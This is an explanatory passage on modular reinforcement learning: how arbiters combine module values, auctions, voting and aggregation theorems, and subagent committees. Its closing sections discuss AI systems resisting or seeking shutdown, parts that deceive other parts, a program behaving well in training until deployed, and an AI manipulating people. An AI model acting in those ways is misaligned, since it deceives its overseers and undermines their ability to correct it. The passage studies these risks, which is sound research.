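The main argument for decomposition is that simple values are easier to learn. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with five pieces of fruit. They trained networks of the same size on 1,000 example positions, giving some the true values of the best route and others the egocentric sums. An agent with the true values plays far better in theory, but the networks learned those values so poorly that the ones trained on egocentric sums played better. The egocentric networks improved further when they learned a separate value for each piece of fruit. Their advantage tended to collapse as γ approached 1, because of attractors.

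The best-known success is on Ms. Pac-Man itself. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward and trained close to 1,800 separate value functions. Each covered about a thousand states, whereas the whole game has around 10⁷⁷. From the standard start, their agent scored 25,304 points, compared with a human baseline of 15,693 and 6,673 for the best earlier learning system. From varied starting points, it scored 23,770, compared with 15,375 and 2,251.

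Their system also received the positions of objects already picked out from the screen. That information alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because a standard single learner with much the same information scored only 2,423. However, the designers also supplied other knowledge, including how to divide up the reward and how heavily to penalize contact with a ghost.

A plain sum of the modules' agnostic values was not enough either. The score climbed to about 10,000 and then fell. As the ghost modules learned more, their penalties outweighed the few pellets left at the end of a level. The team fixed this by rescaling the combined score of the point-earning modules to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost penalty to match, so the arbiter was partly hand-tuned.

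The same paper reports a score of 999,990, the highest the game's counter can display. This is weaker evidence for arbitration because the agent in that test had an extra module that stored sequences of moves that had cleared a level without losing a life. When the same level appeared again, the module gave those moves such high values that they always had the highest total. This worked because the game started identically every time.

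Later work is more cautious about the choice of arbiter. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) considers using the lowest module value for each action, instead of the sum, when there are several things to avoid, and warns that neither rule guarantees an optimal result. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition* returns to Sarsa-style learning from the arbiter's choices. It also transforms the modules' values so that their sum respects a strict order of priority, combining addition with the fixed ranking used in many robots.

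Dulberg and colleagues, whose modular agent also chose actions by summed Q-values, suggest that it needed so little random exploration because its modules explore for one another. When the agent takes one module's preferred action, it reaches states that the other modules would not have led it to, and those modules learn from them. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* later found that modular agents met their needs better in a range of simulated environments.

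However, the 2022 experiment used γ = 0.5, the setting that worked best for the single network. At that setting, a reward on the fifth step counts for about 6 percent of its full value. The modules used Q-learning, so their sums contained the egocentric error, but such heavy discounting left little distant reward for the error to inflate. The results therefore don't show that the same design would work with modules that discount future rewards less.

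### Reading the modules' values

Separate values also help an overseer see why the agent chose an action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain an agent's choice by subtracting each module's value for one action from its value for another. For the delivery robot, going forward beats staying by 0.08 in the speed module but loses by 0.02 in the people module and 0.05 in the battery module. The total alone would hide this conflict. If there are too many modules to read, the method picks out the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages.

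The explanation is accurate only if the modules' values are. The battery module's value for going forward is calculated as if the robot will turn round at the next step, which it will not do if the speed module keeps outweighing the battery module. Juozapaitis and colleagues found a case of this in a grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs. An egocentric agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into the wall beside it. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the gold module's values were calculated as if the agent could still collect some gold first. The module's output was therefore misleading, because the agent never went to fetch the gold. Even so, the researchers worked out why the agent was stuck by comparing the modules' values.

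They fix this with a version of Q-learning in which every module learns from the action with the highest total. They proved that each module's values converge to what the optimal agent will earn, provided the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action. Ordinary Sarsa is less suitable for explanation because its values also reflect the random moves the agent made to explore during training, which engineers usually switch off before use.

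Accurate values can reveal that an agent is pursuing the wrong thing. In a simulated Moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that "shaping" rewards, small bonuses meant to guide learning, determined almost every decision, while the rewards for landing safely and not crashing had little effect. The agent still landed well, so the problem wasn't visible in its behaviour.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) points out that a reward component can contribute a great deal to the total value without affecting the agent's choice, if it contributes the same amount whatever the agent does. The paper therefore measures *influence*, roughly how far the agent's preferred action would shift without that component. In one test, a simulated two-legged robot stopped in front of an obstacle. The penalty for falling had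 become the dominant influence, which indicated that the robot was standing still to avoid a fall.

Learning many values is harder than learning one. A simple version of the method by MacGlashan and colleagues performed clearly worse than the single-value original across eight tasks and needed two modifications to match it. The method's values apply only to the agent's current policy. Designers can change the weights on the components and recalculate the total, but the new total does not show how the agent would behave after retraining with those weights.

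The values are also predictions and may be wrong, so overseers need to compare them with the rewards that arrive. This comparison would expose the Pac-Boy trap, where each fruit module keeps predicting fruit within three steps and never receives any. MacGlashan and colleagues made the same comparison for their own Moon lander. Most predictions matched the results, but the one for the landing bonus stopped changing after touchdown. The simulator waited many steps before giving the bonus, and nothing the agent could observe changed in the meantime. The researchers gave the agent a timer that started when it stopped moving, and the prediction improved.

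## The rabbit and the wolf: modules whose rewards cannot be compared

Adding up Q-values works only if a value of 1 means the same thing in every module. A team that writes all the rewards can ensure this, but a programmer who reuses somebody else's module can't count on it. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem with a rabbit, a wolf and a piece of food on a 5-by-5 grid. The rabbit can move north, south, east or west. When it eats the food, new food appears elsewhere. When the wolf catches the rabbit, the rabbit reappears in a new place.

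The agent has two modules. FindFood earns 1 when the rabbit eats and −0.1 on every other step, to represent growing hunger. AvoidWolf earns −1 when the wolf catches the rabbit and 0.1 on every other step. Each module tracks only the rabbit and either the food or the wolf, so it has 625 states instead of 15,625.

### Multiplying by ten

Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, works through a simplified case in which the food is to the rabbit's right and the wolf is between them. The example uses a two-step lookahead, a discount factor γ of 0.9, and a reward of 0.5 to AvoidWolf for a safe step.

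| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| AvoidWolf | 0.95 | −0.40 |
| Sum | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| FindFood, rewards × 10 | 6.20 | 8.00 |
| New sum | 7.15 | 7.60 |

(The thesis prints 0.72 for the first value, an arithmetic slip that does not affect the choice.)

With the original rewards, the rabbit moves left, away from the wolf. If FindFood had been written with rewards ten times as large, the rabbit would move right and the wolf would catch it. Any multiplier above 7.5 has this effect. Both modules would still rank the two moves as before, and FindFood would behave the same when run alone, so a programmer who tested each module separately would find nothing wrong.

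### Five conditions and Arrow's theorem

An arbiter that ignored each module's scale would avoid this. Simpkins and Isbell recount an argument, which Bhat, Isbell and Mateas made in 2006, that such an arbiter must have some other defect. The argument treats the modules as voters and the agent's action as the result of the election. It asks for five properties:

- *Universality*: the arbiter can handle any set of modules.
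- *Unanimity*: if every module prefers action A, the agent takes A.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the choice between A and B depends only on the modules' values for A and B, whatever other actions are available.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one module's Q-values by a positive number does not change the choice.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no module gets its way every time.

With two actions, a majority vote with a rule for ties satisfies all five. The argument's conclusion is that no arbiter can satisfy all five with three or more actions. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. If three modules rank the actions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

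The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of problem is general. No rule that combines voters' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking can satisfy universality, unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship together. Q-values contain more information than rankings, but the theorem still applies to them if programmers are free to stretch and shift each module's numbers. Independence means that the arbiter can use only two numbers from each module when it compares A with B. Since stretching and shifting can turn 0.80 and 0.62 into 8,000 and 3, the arbiter can rely only on which number is larger, which is the same information a ranking gives.

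Some designers rescale the values and give up independence. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (Tajmajer, 2017) rescales each module's values so that its worst action scores 0 and its best scores 1, then adds the scores. In the rabbit's case, left and right would tie at 1 each. A third action could break the tie even if the rabbit never took it. If its FindFood value were far below those of left and right, FindFood's scores for left and right would move closer together, and left would win. If its AvoidWolf value were the very low one instead, right would win.

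Tajmajer also shows that adding rescaled scores can pick a bad compromise. A cleaning robot faces a wall and can go left, straight or right. One module scores these options 0, 0.6 and 1, and the other scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. Going straight has the highest total, 1.1, so the robot hits the wall. To fix this, Tajmajer gives each module an extra weight that rises when a large reward or penalty is near.

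### Multiplying values instead of adding them

The impossibility argument relies on programmers being free to shift values as well as stretch them, whereas the scale condition in the list mentions only stretching. This matters because, if every value is positive and only the scales differ, an arbiter can multiply the modules' values together. It then prefers A to B when

Q₁(A)/Q₁(B) × Q₂(A)/Q₂(B) × … > 1

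Multiplying one module's values by ten also multiplies the top and bottom of its fraction by ten, so the fraction stays the same. The comparison does not depend on any other actions, it respects unanimity, and no single module determines the result. It therefore meets four of the conditions for any number of actions, and it also meets universality if we consider only modules with positive values. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem uses the same product.

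The product rule does not solve the rabbit's problem, however, because AvoidWolf gives one move a negative value. When values can be negative, a move that both modules rate as terrible can get a positive product. The programmer could add a constant to both of AvoidWolf's values to make them positive, but the choice of constant can change which move wins. Adding 1 gives products of 1.21 for left and 0.48 for right, so left wins at any scale. Adding 10 gives 6.79 for left and 7.68 for right, so the rabbit goes right, into the wolf.

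Such shifts are easy to introduce by accident. In a game that never ends, with γ at 0.9, an extra reward of 1 on every step adds 10 to all of a module's Q-values without changing its preferences. Multiplying the modules' Q-values together is an exception to the impossibility result, but it only helps if zero has a fixed meaning in every module. This might be true if each module counted an amount of something, such as parcels or litres, in its own units.

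### Arbi-Q: learning which module to obey

Simpkins and Isbell give up non-dictatorship. Their arbiter, Arbi-Q, is itself a reinforcement learner with its own reward, and its possible actions are "obey FindFood" and "obey AvoidWolf". Each step runs as follows:

1. The arbiter picks the module with the highest value in its own table for the current state, apart from some random picks during training.
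2. That module picks its own highest-valued action, again with some random exploration, and the rabbit takes it.
3. The arbiter uses its own reward to update the value of obeying that module in that state.
4. Every module, obeyed or not, uses its own reward to update its value for the action the rabbit took.

The arbiter never uses the modules' Q-values. If FindFood's rewards become ten times larger, its highest-valued move stays the same, so the arbiter's learning problem doesn't change. The arbiter's own reward is 1 when the rabbit eats, 0 when the wolf catches it, and 0.5 on any other step. In the earlier example, following FindFood is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 and following AvoidWolf is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the rabbit moves left whatever the scale of the modules' rewards.

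Simpkins and Isbell compared Arbi-Q with an agent that added up its modules' Q-values. They paused training at regular intervals to measure the average score per step over 1,000 test runs. Then they multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by ten and trained both agents again. The summing agent settled at a lower score than before. Arbi-Q's score did not fall, and it was similar to the summing agent's score with matching rewards. Arbi-Q did equally well when its modules used Q-learning, whose inflated values can mislead a summing arbiter. The comparison somewhat favours Arbi-Q, though, because its reward was the test score itself, which the summing agent never received.

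Gupta, Anand and colleagues (*Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) later tested Arbi-Q in a version of the rabbit's world, on a racetrack, and in the Atari game Qbert. It was again unaffected by the scale of the rewards, but it learned slowly and settled on mediocre policies in all three. The researchers also noticed that the horizontal axes of the 2019 graphs are scaled differently, and that Arbi-Q had needed orders of magnitude more training than the summing agent.

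Gupta and colleagues blame the way Arbi-Q gives one module complete control. In their rabbit world, the predator is nearly always chasing the rabbit, so following the food module is dangerous in almost any state, but a rabbit that always follows the predator module does not collect food. Their own arbiter, GRACIAS, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each state and adds up the weighted Q-values. It can reduce the influence of a module with oversized rewards and still find actions that are good for both modules. Over five training runs per game, it learned good policies even when the rewards were badly mismatched. Adding up the unweighted Q-values also worked well in the two simpler games after the researchers matched the rewards by trial and error.

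### Who writes the arbiter's reward?

Both Arbi-Q and GRACIAS need someone to write a reward for the agent as a whole. Simpkins and Isbell consider this a small burden, but concede that how to do it is not obvious. They suggest asking why the rabbit should avoid wolves or eat at all, or imagining the score in a video game.

In their own reward, eating earns 0.5 more than an ordinary step and meeting the wolf earns 0.5 less, so one meal exactly makes up for one death. A designer who thinks death is worse than that has to decide how much worse. Previously, the answer depended by accident on the scales of the modules' rewards. With Arbi-Q the designer has to choose it deliberately, which is an improvement, but the designer can still choose wrongly.

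Mark Humphrys encountered this problem with a simulated house robot that cleaned floors, put out fires and followed strangers. *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) mentions a reward for the whole robot under which the best policy was to jump in and out of the charging plug non-stop.

Adding an arbiter also reduces the benefit of splitting up the task. If the arbiter needs the whole grid as input, its table has 15,625 × 2 entries, one for each pair of state and module. That is still half as large as the 15,625 × 4 table a single learner would need.

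### Bidding for control

Humphrys looked for a way to do without the overall reward during learning. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, proposed that modules compete for control, each with a strength that reflects how much it stands to lose. For every state, a module learns a W-value, which estimates how much worse off it is when the agent obeys another module. The highest W-value wins. After each step, every module that lost moves its W-value towards

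Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ maxₐ Qᵢ(s′, a))

The first term is the return module *i* predicted for its own preferred action. The bracketed term is the reward it received instead, plus the discounted value of the state the agent reached.

Suppose module 1 assigns Q-values of 1.1 and 1 to two actions, and module 2 assigns them 0 and 0.9. An arbiter that followed the module with the highest Q-value would take the first action, for a total Q-value of 1.1. But module 1 loses only 0.1 if the agent takes the second action, whereas module 2 loses 0.9 if it takes the first. W-learning therefore picks the second action, for a total of 1.9.

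Humphrys compared several arbiters on the house robot, scoring each in points per 100 steps:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Single learner | 6.3 |
| Hand-written priority list | 8.6 |
| W-learning | 13.4 |
| Learned switch with an overall reward | 13.6 |
| Obey the highest Q-value | 15.3 |
| W-learning with direct comparison of losses | 18.2 |

The learned switch works much like Arbi-Q, which it preceded by more than 20 years. The switch needed about 9.6 million stored values, whereas basic W-learning needed 1,600. However, a search program still used the overall reward to set the competing modules' rewards. It tried many combinations of reward sizes and kept those that scored best on the whole task.

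The search was necessary because W-learning is sensitive to the scale of each module's rewards. In the rabbit's case, AvoidWolf would lose 1.35 (0.95 + 0.40) and FindFood only 0.18 (0.80 − 0.62), so AvoidWolf takes control. Multiplying FindFood's rewards by ten raises its loss to 1.8, enough for FindFood to take control instead and lead the rabbit to the wolf.

Another weakness of W-learning is that the leading module does not update its W-value. Humphrys explains in *W-learning (Minimize the Worst Unhappiness)* that one unlucky experience can therefore give a module an exaggerated value that nothing corrects. The suggested fix is to choose winners partly at random at first, so that each module's estimate rests on several samples before the competition settles.

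### When exaggeration pays

In W-learning, a fixed formula sets the strength of each module's claim. Other designs train each module to choose its own bids, which can reward exaggeration. If bidding carries no penalty and the highest bidder takes control, a module never loses by bidding more, so training pushes bids up until they are a poor measure of what is at stake. When Shabadi and Mallik (2026) removed the bidding penalty in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, every module overbid and performance fell.

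A second-price (Vickrey) auction removes the gain from overbidding. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which training subtracts from the winner's reward. Suppose AvoidWolf bids its true stake of 1.35. If FindFood bids 2, it wins control worth 0.18 to it and pays 1.35, for a net loss of 1.17. AvoidWolf can't gain by underbidding either. If FindFood bids its true stake of 0.18, AvoidWolf pays 0.18 with any winning bid. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays. If winners pay their own bids instead, they gain by bidding below their true stakes. In the textbook case with two bidders, each bids half its true stake.

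Shabadi and Mallik tested two simpler penalties on a simulated robot that feeds up to eight wandering cats, with one module per cat. One penalizes only the winner, in proportion to its bid, and the other penalizes every bidder. The score was the number of cats fed minus the number that left hungry. The robot scored 72.5 when every bidder was penalized and 49.4 when only the winner was. The best single learner scored 51.8, and a neural-network version of W-learning scored −10.3.

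Their guarantees apply at equilibrium, where no module can do better by changing only its own bidding. When only the winner pays, the module with the most to gain from control wins it in any equilibrium without randomized bids, provided that its lead is large enough and the maximum bid is high enough. When everyone pays and there are at least three modules, equilibrium bids are random. The module with the most to gain then wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁), where G₁ is its gain from control and G₂ is the next largest gain. This is 75 percent if G₁ is twice G₂. The version in which everyone pays has the weaker guarantee but did better with the cats.

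Neither version adds up the interests of the losing modules, so the robot may go to a far corner to feed one cat that is about to leave, even if feeding several cats waiting together on the opposite side would earn more reward.

An auction leaves a record of bids, which could help an overseer see when modules disagree. But the bids also depend on the payment rule. On the cat task, modules mostly bid low when all of them paid and spread their bids more evenly when only the winner paid. In the Atari game Assault, most bids were zero, so ties made the choice of which module took control almost random. The auction agent still beat the single learner there, perhaps because splitting up the task had made it easier to learn.

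No payment rule makes the modules' units comparable. If FindFood's rewards are multiplied by ten, its truthful bid rises from 0.18 to 1.8. It then wins, pays 1.35 and still gains by its own measure. The cat modules avoid this problem because they are copies of one another. When Shabadi and Mallik added a module for charging the battery, they boosted its bids according to the battery level, so the designers again set the exchange rate between modules.

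### Sharing one reward

Another way to make the units match is to derive every module's reward from the same source. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) does this with an internal market. At each step, the modules hold a second-price auction for the right to act. The winner receives the environment's reward plus a discounted payment based on the winning bid at the next step, so all the money ultimately comes from one reward for the whole agent.

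Chang and colleagues proved that if each module's stake equals the best total reward the agent can expect after that module acts, truthful bidding is each module's best strategy whatever the others do, and it makes the agent optimal. In practice the modules have to infer those stakes from later bids, and truthful bidding is then guaranteed to be best only if the others also bid truthfully. Selfish bidding can thus produce coherent behaviour, but the modules in this market don't have separately written objectives to reconcile.

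The same is true of the insect-inspired forager that Staples tested. Its arbiter weights four controllers by learned priority, but they all share one reward, which gives 10 for reaching food, −10 for a collision, −25 for each step close to a predator, and some smaller penalties. A priority of 2 therefore can't result from one author choosing larger reward values than the others, as it might if separate teams had written the controllers.

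The modular agent's average return of −2,799 was better than the recurrent network's and well ahead of a simpler network's −4,728. But an agent would lose roughly 2,800 by spending 100 of an episode's 256 steps within the predator's reach, so even the best design was far from escaping reliably. In a separate experiment with three training runs, the averages were very different, at −515 for the modular agent and −987 for the recurrent network. Unlike the two networks, the modular agent also had a built-in sense of heading and a special memory, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from the arbiter.

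## Committees of subagents: when several objectives behave as one

Modules that share one reward can act coherently, but modules with different objectives can also act together as if they had a single goal. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about the form that goal must take. Much of the later work, where the modules are usually called "subagents", deals with agents that violate the theorem's assumptions.

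### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi wrote about people in a society, but the theorem applies equally well to modules in an agent. It concerns choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The theorem assumes that:

- each module ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities it assigns to the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities;
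- the agent as a whole also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function of its own;
- whenever every module is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent.

The modules and the agent must also use the same probabilities. It follows that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the modules' utilities, plus a constant:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + c

The third assumption means that the agent's value for a lottery can depend only on each module's expected utility. Suppose lottery A gives two modules expected utilities of 1 and 0, and lottery B gives them 0 and 1. A coin toss between A and B gives them 0.5 each. Because the agent also maximizes expected utility, its value for the toss must be halfway between its values for A and B. Its value for any other mixture of lotteries must likewise be the average of their values, weighted by probability. Only a weighted sum of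 the modules' expected utilities, plus a constant, meets this requirement. If the agent must also prefer any lottery that is better for some module and worse for none, the weights can all be positive.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that an AI combining preferences in some other way can make a choice that is bad for everyone it serves. Suppose a compromise route gives a robot's speed and battery modules 0.4 each, while a coin toss gives 1 to one module and 0 to the other. An arbiter might try to be fair by scoring each outcome according to its worst-off module. The compromise then scores 0.4 and both results of the toss score 0, so the arbiter chooses the compromise. But each module expects 0.5 from the toss, so both prefer the toss.

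The arbiter could instead score each option by what the worst-off module *expects* before the toss. The toss then scores 0.5, so the arbiter chooses it. But this arbiter no longer maximizes expected utility. Once the coin lands, following the result scores 0 and tossing again scores 0.5, so it keeps tossing and never sets off, much like Pac-Boy's player in an attractor state.

Harsanyi's result avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem because it deals with one fixed set of utility functions, not a rule that must work for every possible set. If FindFood's utilities become ten times larger, the designer can restore the old behaviour by dividing its weight by ten, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which weights were right to begin with.

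The economist Amartya Sen criticized Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recount in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the standard objection is that the utility numbers may have no connection to well-being. This objection matters less for a robot, because its designer can want coherent choices without claiming that the total measures anyone's welfare.

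### Committees with a veto

Harsanyi's second assumption is that the agent can rank every pair of options. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that an agent can lack such a ranking without being irrational. Wentworth's example is a committee that chooses pizza toppings and changes its order only if every member agrees.

The same thing can happen when a delivery robot needs both spare time and spare charge. Suppose its speed module ranks routes only by spare time and its battery module only by spare charge. The robot switches routes when doing so increases at least one of the two and reduces neither.

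| Route | Spare minutes | Spare units of charge |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | 0 | 0 |
| Canal | 1 | 2 |
| Bridge | 2 | 3 |
| Market | 3 | 1 |

If the robot starts on the hill route and the canal route becomes available, it switches. If the market route then opens, the battery module vetoes a switch to it. But if the market route opens first, the robot takes it, and the speed module then vetoes a switch to the canal route. The robot's final route therefore depends on which of the two opens first.

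No utility function over the routes can describe this behaviour. The robot won't switch between canal and market in either direction, or between market and bridge. If that meant the routes in each pair were equally good, all three would have the same utility, but the robot does switch from canal to bridge. Its preferences are *incomplete*, because for some pairs it keeps whichever route it already has.

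Even so, no series of switches can leave either module worse off, because the robot accepts a switch only if both modules end up with at least as much as before. A committee that decided by majority vote would be more vulnerable. Majority voting can rank options in a cycle, so a trader could charge the committee a small fee for each switch and bring it back to where it started, minus the fees.

Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. Financial markets are the main real example. A market's behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on past trades, so two markets with identical prices may respond differently to the same offer.

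One commenter on the post objected that the committee's preferences depend mostly on the unanimity rule. If one member can retaliate when it doesn't get what it wants, for instance, those preferences change. With enough freedom in choosing the rules, a committee can reproduce almost any pattern of choices, so an agent's choices alone are poor evidence that it contains subagents. Incomplete preferences also don't determine which of two unranked options the agent picks when it has to choose and holds neither.

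### Would the members merge?

A more serious objection is that veto committees pass up gains. Suppose that half the time the robot is on the canal route and can switch only to the market route. The other half of the time, it is on the market route and can switch only to the bridge route. It refuses both switches, leaving an average of 2 spare minutes and 1.5 units of charge. If each module gave up its veto in the case where it loses, both would gain overall, with averages of 2.5 minutes and 2 units.

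*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) makes this argument with the same numbers, using pizza toppings as the example. Wentworth credits the argument to Nate Soares and concludes that the 2019 post was wrong. Once the members have made their deal, the committee ranks the routes in the order bridge, market, canal, hill, and acts like a single utility maximizer.

The deal needs adjusting if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose the bridge offer comes up three quarters of the time and the market offer one quarter. Waiving both vetoes would then reduce the average spare time from 2.5 minutes to 2.25. The members can fix this by holding a random draw before the offers arrive that removes the speed module's veto one third of the time. On average, the robot then has 2.75 spare minutes instead of 2.5, and 1.5 units of charge instead of 1.25.

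This matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make agents easier to shut down. An agent with no preference between being shut down now and later would have no reason to resist or seek shutdown. If such agents tend to complete their preferences, they might develop a reason to do one or the other.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their own argument. The members have to plan ahead when they make the deal, yet they consider only the next switch when they vote. They also need to agree on how often each offer will come up. Critics add that incomplete preferences may come from missing information or limited computing power rather than from subagents, in which case there are no members to make a deal. Most robot modules can't negotiate, so a designer or a training process would have to do any merging.

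A group can also keep some of its indecision and still use weighted sums. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent an undecided member by a set of utility functions instead of one. They introduce a principle for respecting agreement when some members reserve judgment. Under this principle, for every choice of one utility function per member, the group has a utility function that is a weighted sum of those chosen.

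### When the members make different predictions

Harsanyi's theorem requires all parties to share the same probabilities, but separately trained modules may not. In Pac-Boy, for example, each egocentric fruit module assumed that the player would head for its own piece of fruit. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out the best compromises between people or countries that build a machine together but expect different things to happen. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, where each party judges by its own beliefs.

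*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

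A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. It gives Alice everything if her share of the weight is above two thirds, gives Bob everything if it is below one third, and halves the cake in between, whatever the colour. To carry out the bet, the robot has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the robot observed. It then picks the action *a* that maximizes

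w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o, a]

Here *o* is the observation, and P₁ and E₁ are Alice's probability and expectation. Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving the cake to Alice then scores 13.5, halving it scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5.

Critch proved that every Pareto-optimal policy follows this rule for some pair of starting weights. Over many observations, priority shifts towards the party whose predictions come true. The formula works like Bayes' rule, except that it updates how much each party's goals count. The proof assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

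The gain from the bet depends on that disagreement. Under any single probability of red, the bet has an expected total utility of 30, compared with 40 for sharing. The agent could instead have one set of beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that, under a modified version of Harsanyi's indifference condition, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of theirs. If Alice and Bob count equally, their average belief is 50 percent red, and the robot halves the cake.

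For modules inside one agent, the second approach often seems more sensible. Suppose a delivery robot's speed module predicts street events better than its people module does. Critch's rule would give more weight to arriving quickly, but the speed module's better forecasts are no reason to care less about hitting someone. Critch also notes that a Pareto-optimal policy can be unfair, since it can serve one party and ignore the other. Parties may also gain by misreporting their beliefs.

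### Parts that work against each other

The theorems above combine the modules' preferences, which are taken as given, and don't cover the possibility that one module might interfere with another. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call this problem *subsystem alignment*. They imagine an agent in which one part tries to form accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is achieving its goals. If the goal-seeking part becomes much more capable, fooling the belief-forming part may be easier for it than changing the world.

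Demski and Garrabrant argue that each part of an agent, like the sub-agent that builds the stairs of a house, needs a simpler goal than the whole agent has. A part that pursues its simpler goal strongly enough may find ways to achieve it that harm the whole. For this reason, they want designs that stay safe even if one part becomes far more capable than another.

When a search produces the parts, their goals may be wrong from the start. For example, a search for programs that make good pizza might find one that pursues kneading dough instead. A capable program like this might work out that it was in training and behave well until it was deployed, so tests during training could miss the conflict.

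One commenter on *Subsystem Alignment*, the blog post version of this argument, objected that a subgoal can come with limits on time, on the available actions, or on unfamiliar strategies. For example, a person can try to write a good blog post without sacrificing everything else to that goal. Another commenter, who builds machine learning models, argued that engineers can often restrict a part's output so tightly that little can go wrong. If a model can only choose which items to show a user, even a very intelligent replacement would have limited power to do harm. A third replied that such limits don't solve the basic problem of giving a part a goal that its builders can't fully specify.

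Garrabrant also considered the example of conflicting subsystems unrealistic, and thought an agent was much more likely to go wrong in some random direction than through a part becoming too good at the job its programmers gave it.

Steven Byrnes argues in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) that designers may have good reasons to build parts with conflicting goals. For example, a young bird has to learn to sing well and decide how long to practise. The part of its brain that controls singing should get more reward when the song sounds better, but the part that controls whether it practises should get more reward from practice when the song sounds *worse*, because the bird then has more to learn. A single signal can't serve both purposes, and Byrnes cites neuroscience research suggesting that birds use two.

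A single signal can also encourage wishful thinking. Byrnes imagines a camper who is frightened by a huge spider, and whose whole brain then adjusts to make such an experience less likely. The camper might learn to avoid spiders, but might also become worse at noticing them. The parts of the brain that form beliefs therefore need a signal that rewards accuracy, even when the truth is unpleasant.

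Byrnes applies the same reasoning to an advanced AI inventing a solar panel. If one reward trains both its planning and its conversation, it may choose its words to manipulate people into helping with the project. Byrnes would rather train the part that talks only for clear and honest communication. The planning part might then have an incentive to deceive or manipulate the part that talks. Byrnes accepts this risk, but thinks some conflict of this kind is probably unavoidable, since human feedback and further training also push an AI away from its current goals.

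One commenter objected that evolution could tune the strength of competing drives over millions of birds in a fairly stable environment, whereas an AI's abilities and surroundings may change quickly, so a balance that worked at first might later fail. Byrnes agreed that this was possible. The argument for separate signals rests on analogies and thought experiments, so it gives a reason to consider them but doesn't show that they would make an AI safer.

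### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit (2024) calls for a mathematical theory that treats a whole and its parts as the same kind of object. For example, a company and its employees would both count as agents, and the theory could describe the company gaining power at the employees' expense. Kulveit hopes it could also define what it means for an agent to treat its parts kindly instead of suppressing them.

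A reviewer of the post used a small model to show why the level of description matters. Two players each choose heads, tails, or a coin toss. If a player believes the opponent can anticipate a fixed choice, tossing the coin can be strictly better than choosing heads or tails. Each player's toss is then rational, but the two tosses together don't make sense as the act of a single expected-utility maximizer, because no such agent strictly prefers a random mixture of outcomes to every outcome in the mixture.

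Richard Ngo doubts that a coalition should be an expected-utility maximizer. *Coalitional agency* starts from the idea that agents try to protect their existing goals. A later essay by Ngo criticizes maximizing a weighted sum of utilities. If Alice and Bob both value each extra cake as much as the last, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum gives all the cakes to whichever of them has more weight. If their weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets them. It can't value fairness, and Alice and Bob each have a reason to lie about their utilities. Ngo suggests that subagents would do better to agree on procedures that reward honesty, such as prediction markets for beliefs and auctions for control.

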